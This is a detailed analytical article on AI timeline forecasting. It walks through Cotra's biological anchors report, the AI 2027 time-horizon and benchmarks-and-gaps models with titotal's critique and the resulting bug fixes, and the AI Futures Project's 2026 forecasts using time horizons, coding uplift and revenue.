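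Cotra had little evidence about how quickly training methods improve. Her main source was a 2020 study of six image-recognition systems by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match a result from 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose slower rates because, she argued, researchers could aim directly at a narrow image test but not at a transformative system, which might also require progress on several problems at once.

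A reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* quotes the rates Cotra settled on. The computation needed would halve every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every three and a half years for the lifetime anchor. She also limited the total improvement to between two and five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The limit for the medium-horizon anchor was three orders of magnitude, which halving every two years would reach in twenty years.

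If the requirement turned out to be above even the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so her forecast could never exceed 90% by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* tabulates her results for three sets of assumptions:

| Chance of arrival | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
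| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The conservative median was 2090. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a best-guess median of 2052 and a 10% chance by 2031.

### The 2022 update

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to 2040. She gave a 35% chance of arrival by 2036, up from her own 15% in 2020, and a 60% chance by 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on another forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader there suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, so that people wouldn't think they were safe until 2040.

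The first reason Cotra listed was that she had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI development would be enough, because the resulting systems could then learn to do science. If human developers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, developers working ten times faster would need one year. Part of the ten-year shift in her median therefore comes from a change of milestone.

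A lower bar also made short horizons more plausible, since an AI that writes code for AI research may not need to learn new skills over months. Cotra gave explicit weight to the possibility that simply making language models as large as a brain would be enough. She expected investment and AI itself to speed up research. Large models had continued to improve with scale, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, equivalent to a little under two years of growth at her rates.

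One discovery, however, pushed the forecast later. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the most efficient way to train a language model uses more data, relative to the model's size, than Cotra had assumed. Because she had fixed the size by reference to the brain, this raised her estimate of the computation needed. A reader found it odd that a more efficient way of training AI should delay its arrival. The delay resulted from her choice of anchor. If she had fixed the level of performance instead of the size, the discovery would have brought the date forward.

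Readers also questioned why the new distribution assigns 3.75 percentage points of probability to each year from 2036 to 2040 but only one point to each year in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending was rising fast and couldn't keep rising for long without a transformative result, though she said she might smooth the numbers if she thought about it more. She warned that she had an incentive to revise her forecast too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, and that her friends' belief in early dates pulled her the other way.

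None of the changes simply raised the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, as a reader pointed out in a 2026 exchange on Astral Codex Ten. A commenter on the 2022 post had asked Cotra whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, because they had heard that newer data suggested it doubled every year.

### The growth rates against the data

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that kept Cotra's basic structure and let AI accelerate AI research. Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 with Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and reports that Davidson's change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. He also describes a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 between the two models' inputs and Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Effective compute had grown about three times as fast each year as Cotra and Davidson expected:

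| Growth per year | Cotra | Epoch's data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used in training | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

(The 2.8x is what her other two figures imply.)

Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close. She did not account for training runs getting longer, but most of the error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. The image test was easy, and the simplest improvements on it had already been made.

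The effect on the date follows from a simple formula. At a constant rate of growth,

years to close the gap = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(growth per year)

The middle of Cotra's mixture is about twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Growth of 3.6x a year would cover that distance in 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. Growth of 10.7x a year would cover it in 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years. Correcting only algorithmic progress, to 3.0x a year, gives 13 years, so that input accounts for more than eight years of the ten-year difference. Cotra's choice to assume slower algorithmic progress than her source matters less, since the source's 16-month halving time would have given a wait of 18 years.

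Growth at the slower rate from 2020 gives a date of 2042, eight years before Cotra's actual median. Some of the difference comes from her limits on algorithmic progress, which eventually slow growth. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model, its forecast for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's median estimate, because the weights are symmetrical. Alexander concludes that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, but choosing a different anchor would have mattered a good deal. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median if it grew at a constant rate from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020.

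| Anchor | At 3.6x a year | At 10.7x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At Cotra's growth rate, the long-horizon anchor puts the milestone 13 years later than the short-horizon anchor. At the faster rate, the difference is seven years. Faster growth makes every disagreement about the requirement matter less, and with it even the evolution anchor's requirement could be met before 2040.

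Only part of this correction has happened so far. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of 3.6x for five years, which put it more than two orders of magnitude, or about four years, ahead of Cotra's path. The other six years of the correction depend on the faster growth continuing. If growth had dropped back to 3.6x a year in 2025, the twelve orders of magnitude would take until 2037.

The milestone hasn't arrived either, so people who call 2050 wrong are comparing it with newer forecasts. The data contradict Cotra's growth rates but provide little evidence about her anchors. At Epoch's rates, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's median in about 2025 without transforming the economy. This is some evidence against that anchor, which has the least weight in her forecast. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI already does most tasks that take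 people seconds. But Cotra's horizon is how long a system must wait for feedback in training, and a system trained mostly on quick feedback may still carry out long tasks.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the 2026 rejoinders

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the approach in 2021. He argued that nothing ties the computation that evolution or a brain used to the computation that engineers will need, and that a change of paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected transformative AI to arrive earlier than forecast, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would look for better ones in the meantime and probably find them.

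Alexander sided partly with Cotra and partly with Yudkowsky. As of early 2026 he saw no new paradigm, and progress had continued to follow measurable trends in computation, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates required only that either a new paradigm arrive or the existing one produce results more quickly, and the second seemed to be happening.

Critics of the retrospective reply that AI did change in the way Yudkowsky meant. From 2024, developers greatly improved models by letting them compute for longer while answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecast based on training computation alone would miss gains from longer computation while answering. Others respond that these gains were a one-off, since long answers soon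 cost more than hiring a person, and that most of the progress still came from training. Alexander treats the change as a bend in one trend, too small to show on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

The critics also distrust the way the anchors cancel out. Adding an estimate based on worms and another based on a child's brain may leave the average unchanged, but both estimates are a reason to doubt the process that produced the one in the middle. The critics argue that averaging can't help if the forecaster doesn't understand what determines the answer.

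This is a serious problem for the anchors, and the data on growth rates don't resolve it. A defender commenting on Yudkowsky's post partly concedes the problem, calling the method the worst way to forecast AI except for the alternatives. The anchors assume that engineered things lag behind natural ones by a similar factor in different fields, and he says the written support for this was an eight-page document. The assumption could be tested on more artefacts and at earlier dates, but he doesn't know of anyone who has done so. He thinks the forecast dates were too late mainly because Cotra left out the acceleration that AI itself would cause, which Davidson's model later added.

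Another defence is that people misread the report's purpose. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful, even though he agreed with most criticisms of it. The report's case that transformative AI might well come this century is at least as strong as it was in 2020. But the report also bounded how early transformative AI might come, and it gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, which Alexander takes as a typical median forecast in 2026.

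Yudkowsky's own dates are hard to score because he offered few. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. A reader of his post takes his implied median to be 2028 to 2030, and reckons he will have been closer than Cotra if AI able to replace humanity arrives before 2037. The reader gave that a 55% chance. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly said nobody knew, and had given a direction of error only because people pressed him to.

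### Weight on one uncertain quantity and not on the other

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast was an elaborate way of stating a single assumption, that the price of computation would continue to fall. With enough decades of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), even the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has such background conditions, and that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends. He thinks nostalgebraist's broader point was right, since the result did depend on one or two rough inputs. Nostalgebraist had mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly, as another number that readers shouldn't trust too much.

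Cotra gave a probability distribution for the computation needed, but used fixed values for how fast the price of computation would fall and how fast training methods would improve. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, explained in a passage Alexander quotes that this probably made the uncertainty in the forecast too low. With two more years of data than Cotra had, Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

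Cotra carefully modeled her uncertainty about the number of FLOP needed, but included hardly any uncertainty about how fast the world would approach that number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she had spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. She acknowledged in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

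A rough calculation shows the effect of spreading the weight over both growth figures. Suppose each anchor is a single number, its median, and Cotra had given growth of 10.7x a 20% chance and 3.6x an 80% chance. At 3.6x, only the lifetime anchor is within reach by 2032, so the chance of arrival by then is 5%. At 10.7x, the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors are too, and the chance is 65%. The mixture gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 65% = 17%, more than triple the chance at 3.6x alone, while the median stays at about 2041.

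Cotra varied the growth rates in her conservative and aggressive versions, and the chance of arrival by 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%. But these were separate forecasts. Her headline distribution used only the best-guess inputs, so it didn't show how much the result could change with different ones.

Weights can also mislead when a forecaster uses them to adjust for things the model leaves out. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn changed the weights on the anchors to allow for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown unknowns. He told readers to ignore the weights and look only at the final distribution. The adjustment may have improved his forecast, but his weight on the evolution anchor no longer measures how likely he thought it was that training would take that much computation.

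The growth rates were also the part of Cotra's forecast that others could check soonest. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions about hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency with experienced forecasters' answers to tournament questions with dates as early as 2024.

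## The AI 2027 timelines forecast, 2025

Cotra had to guess how computation turns into ability. By 2025 forecasters could extrapolate from measurements of ability, because METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had measured how the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete had grown since 2019. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used this record to support *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

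Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder internally. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of this coder for every research engineer it employs, and each copy would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The forecast assumed no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption.

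### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler of the forecast's two models extends METR's trend until AI can handle long enough tasks. It uses the 80% time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate. Lengths are in working time, so a month is 160 hours and a year is 2,000.

| Input | Lifland's median and 80% interval | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
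| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgement between measured trends |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Guess |
| Shape of growth | 45% exponential, 45% faster, 10% slower | Guess |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Guess informed by price trends |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6), subtracted | Guess |
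| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5x (2.5 to 40) | Guess |

The 15-minute figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only plain measurement. METR's data gave a doubling time of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between these estimates.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to manage six-month tasks in a real company. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were often not experts and did not know the code. Jurkovic required only 1.5 months, one-eightieth of Lifland's figure. He reasoned that the people METR timed had a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform humans well before it could do very long tasks.

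The simulation first calculates how long the wait would be if progress continued at its 2024 pace, then adjusts for AI speeding up the research. With Lifland's inputs, the wait was roughly 60 months at the 2024 pace. The assumed speed-up shortened it to 28 calendar months, for a median of August 2027.

### Adding up the gaps after a benchmark

The other model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR scores automatically. Human experts given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and the best AI system scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They then added time for everything that work at an AI company demands and the benchmark doesn't. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch filled in the same model with their own estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at 2024's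 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

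(The distributions are skewed, so the median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians.)

Lifland and Jurkovic had useful data on the gaps for longer tasks and for cost and speed, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. For work without ready-made feedback, Lifland guessed that removing the automatic scoring would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is even harder to judge, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that could do long projects would already have most of the skill. He had the AI model o3-mini combine the three ranges. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which he used because it seemed roughly right to him.

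*Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor history because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, and they discover more gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. A reply there points out that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI far from doing the real work. The model includes an allowance for unlisted gaps, but the forecasters set its size by the same intuition, at 13% of the total for Lifland and 20% for FutureSearch.

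### From the models' dates to the forecasters' own

| Median and 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon model | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

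FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it endorsed the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which gave it a median of January 2032. The forecasters' guesses mattered more than the choice of model, since this median is three years later than Lifland's from the same method, while the medians from Lifland's two models differ by only 16 months.

Lifland trusted the gaps model much more than the simpler one because it treats each gap explicitly instead of accounting for them all with a longer required horizon. He still moved its median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for flaws in the framework and for other approaches that suggested later dates. FutureSearch also set its forecast later than its model's result, reasoning that a forecaster working within a framework finds it hard to consider every factor. Neither published a calculation deriving the size of the shift from these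 reasons.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, for which he had read the simulation's code. His main target was the faster-than-exponential curve, which had 45% of Lifland's weight and 40% of Jurkovic's. Each doubling on this curve takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction d of the previous one, then

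time for n doublings = T × (1 − d<sup>n</sup>) ÷ (1 − d)

As n grows without limit, the total approaches T ÷ (1 − d). With T = 4.5 and d = 0.9, this is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029, even without AI speeding up research.

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
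| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about the requirement changes the predicted date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only 8 months on the faster curve. The starting point matters just as little on the faster curve. When one reader changed it in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also gives weight to exponential growth. With Lifland's median inputs, the same change delays the predicted date by 13 years on the exponential curve and 8 months on the faster one.

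titotal found little support for this curve. The recent acceleration rested on a few data points and might have been a single jump. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but AI has fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. They had also argued in a footnote that companies now release models sooner after training them, which they took as further evidence of acceleration. titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. And although the 10% figure had a large effect on the date, the simulation treated it as certain.

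Others shared the suspicion. *The practical value of flawed models* had already set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when trying out the code. Lifland told titotal that without that curve, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still above 10%.

The forecasters replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, arguing that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth cannot stay exponential, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Lifland now thought the faster curve should have been given a probability above 45%.

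This is a good argument that the curve bends somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people at everything, which the forecasters called conceivable but unlikely. Lifland also checked the 10% figure against his intuition. He estimated how hard various doublings would be before he saw what rate his answers implied. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and the same rate applied throughout, the horizon would become infinite in 64 months at 7% and in 15 months at 30%.

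The forecasters replied to the nanoseconds paradox that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. That removes the paradox, but it also confirms that the date on this curve depends almost entirely on the doubling time and how quickly it shrinks. The starting horizon, the one input METR had measured directly, hardly matters.

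### Past data and the published graph

titotal then ran the model backwards, a simple hindcast. In 2022 its multiplier for how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress came out at about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had slowed research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. The faster-than-exponential curve also missed METR's earlier measurements badly once the simulation added the speed-up from AI.

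The forecasters traced most of this to a bug that made AI speed up research too much too soon. For the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of the starting research speed multiplier, 1.1, and the final one, 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1, which were 0.1 and 7.5. Their geometric mean is 0.87, so the multiplier should have been 1.87. Fixing the bug made the median forecast nine months later. The faster curve then fitted the past much better, while the exponential curve fitted the early years worse. The forecasters attributed much of the good fit to luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

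The hindcast exposed an error, but it couldn't show which shape of curve was right. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points and found that they fit about equally well. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months. He also drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data to trust, and they put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from within a year to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data were weak evidence either way.

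Even new measurements were ambiguous. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, that implies a doubling time of 7 months, which matches the older and slower trend. Counting from April, when the simulation starts, it implies about 5. (The forecasters' reply gives 4, but it counts a month too few between April and August.)

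The simulation did not produce the curve in the graph that most readers saw. That graph, on the *AI 2027* website, showed METR's data with a curve on which, according to the caption, each doubling of the time horizon got 15% easier. The simulation used 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, nevertheless cited new AI models near the line as some support for their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to call. The forecasters later found that the curve didn't match its caption either, because the code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon. They apologised, but argued that they had understated their case. The mistaken curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central path, so new AI models would have looked better against the correct one.

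titotal also found that the simulation never used the RE-Bench trend. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and got saturation in 2026, but then entered their own ranges. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The fit itself needed a guess at the highest possible score. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the curve implied that AI had almost reached it already. The forecasters defended using judgement here, since people had already scored higher than that. They basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and left it out of the model that replaced this one in December 2025.

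### What the corrections did to the dates

The forecasters had offered to pay people who found errors, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Johnson's comments led to most of the first corrections, in May 2025. The largest of these better accounted for diminishing returns to research. Together with the bug fix, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029 and then to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The May corrections alone moved the gaps model's forecast from December 2028 to March 2030.

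Lifland's move to 2030 was meant to allow for errors like these, and the May corrections used up nearly all of that allowance within weeks. By July 2025 he had also moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. This was reasonable if he thought the corrected model still had as many undiscovered errors as he had first allowed for, but it also suggests that the first allowance was too small.

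The forecasters disagreed with most of the critique and still considered the model one of the best available. But in December 2025 they added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The summary of the April version, posted as *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, had no such warning.

### Whether the two models were independent

Lifland's two medians were 16 months apart, but the models shared many inputs, so their closeness is not independent confirmation. The gaps model uses the time-horizon model's current doubling time and its odds for the shape of growth. The time-horizon model uses a shortened version of the gaps model's estimate for cost and speed. Both use METR's tests and subtract the same lead for companies' internal models, and both relied on the faulty speed-up calculation.

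The two models differ in how they account for gaps other than longer tasks. These gaps make up more than half of Lifland's total in the gaps model, 24.5 of 42.5 months. The simpler model covers them by requiring a ten-year time horizon.

The corrections of May 2025 show how much error the models had in common. The correction for diminishing returns delayed the time-horizon model's forecast by 13 months and the gaps model's by 8. Making faster-than-exponential growth more likely at longer horizons delayed the time-horizon forecast by 5 months but brought the gaps forecast forward by 1. Overall, the two forecasts moved later by 18 and 15 months respectively. Their medians ended 13 months apart, slightly closer than before. The models had therefore agreed about as closely when both were, by Lifland's later estimate, more than a year too early.

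### The scenario's year and the authors' medians

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, close to the forecasters' mode (the single most likely year). With Lifland's inputs, the mode was 2026 in the time-horizon model and 2027 in the gaps model. The forecasters' medians at publication were later, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland.

Newspapers mixed these up when the group published its replacement model. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project lists three errors in the coverage:

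- The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of 2027.
- The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with a date that the new model gave when every input was at its median.
- The same four attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's inputs.

The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode, 2027, with Kokotajlo's new medians. His median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027 makes the delay look a year longer. The group accepted some blame, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

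### Grading the scenario against 2025

*AI 2027* made many predictions about intermediate steps, which its authors could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

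| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | The April model's path | 1.04 times the pace |
| 80% time horizon | The mistaken graph | 0.66 times the pace |

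The time horizon was therefore on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which of the group's curves is used for comparison. The computing power available to AI companies grew mostly as predicted, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research was also lower than the scenario's, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including one that AI agents offered as personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use.

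The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to group the predictions into categories and combine those, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because categories with more predictions then had more influence. The same problem arises when a forecaster weights models equally, since an approach with several variants gets more influence.

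Choosing 65% or 84% of the scenario's pace changes the date by about a year. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same arithmetic at 84% gives spring 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

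Progress that lags behind the scenario may still be ahead of its authors' forecasts. The scenario reaches a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 was about 39 months after publication, which implies 59% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland's median of 2030 was about 63 months after, which implies 37%. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the milestone would arrive in early 2028, before either median. Neither man adopted that date, and in February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

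## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025 to replace the *AI 2027* model. It updated its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. The April and August updates mostly changed inputs and added methods. In November, METR published a measurement that fitted the model badly, which was close to a test of the model within a year of its release.

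### The December model and the April update

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research in three stages. In the first, which ends with the Automated Coder, AI takes over coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, automated researchers improve AI faster and faster. Throughout, more capable AI speeds up the growth of effective compute, which in turn makes AI more capable.

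The December version used only METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecaster guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated how much effective compute would produce that horizon. Kokotajlo's median arrival date was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

By April these forecasts had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Besides using shorter doubling times and, in Kokotajlo's case, a lower required horizon, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had switched to a new version of METR's measurements, which showed a steeper trend, and added three newly tested models. They were also impressed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year only nine months after its release.

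The forecasters also gave a little weight to the views of some researchers at AI companies, who kept predicting even earlier dates for automated AI research than the forecasters did. If nobody at those companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do expect it must count somewhat in favour. The logic is sound, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give these researchers' views, and many other researchers expected later dates.

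### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

In August, Brendan Halstead published his own forecast alongside those of Kokotajlo and Lifland, and the group added methods based on coding uplift and revenue to the one based on time horizons.

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The coding part of the model has three settings: today's uplift, how difficulty is distributed across coding tasks, and the level of capability at which AI alone can do all of them. The forecaster can observe today's uplift, at least in principle. The time-horizon and revenue methods use an outside trend to fix the third setting. Under the uplift method, the forecaster instead enters how fast uplift is growing now, and the model calculates the level of capability consistent with that rate.

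The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, about a year's progress at the current pace. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Because the method ties revenue to the index instead of the calendar, the revenue forecast changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research.

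Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on much besides ability, including profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Revenue growth also varies by company. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue is multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by ten. A tenfold increase takes 12 months at Anthropic's rate and 22 months at 3.5 times a year. The forecasters expected Anthropic's growth to slow and used median rates of five to seven times a year, at which a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months.

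Each forecaster weighted the three methods, and the model combined them in a mixture. Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight because they thought the level of uplift implied by an Automated Coder was clearer than the time horizon or revenue. They also expected uplift to follow a plain exponential more closely than the time horizon does. Time horizons, however, were easier to measure.

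### The uplift calculation

The August update includes a simplified version of the uplift method that needs only three inputs. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

waiting time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The gain (the uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log<sub>2</sub>19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028, counting from mid-August 2026.

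The next table changes his inputs to other values that the update mentions.

| Inputs | Wait | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 and doubling time of 3.5 months | 9 months | May 2027 |

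The required uplift affects the forecast least. The full model's median requirement was 32, and using it adds less than four months. Even a requirement of 100 would add only a year. This is an improvement on the time-horizon method, for which Lifland and Jurkovic chose requirements in 2025 that differed by a factor of 80, or more than six doublings.

But the uplift method moves much of the uncertainty to the starting value. A METR study estimated uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff gave answers with a geometric mean of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures. Using the lowest figure instead of the highest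 changes the forecast date by more than two and a half years.

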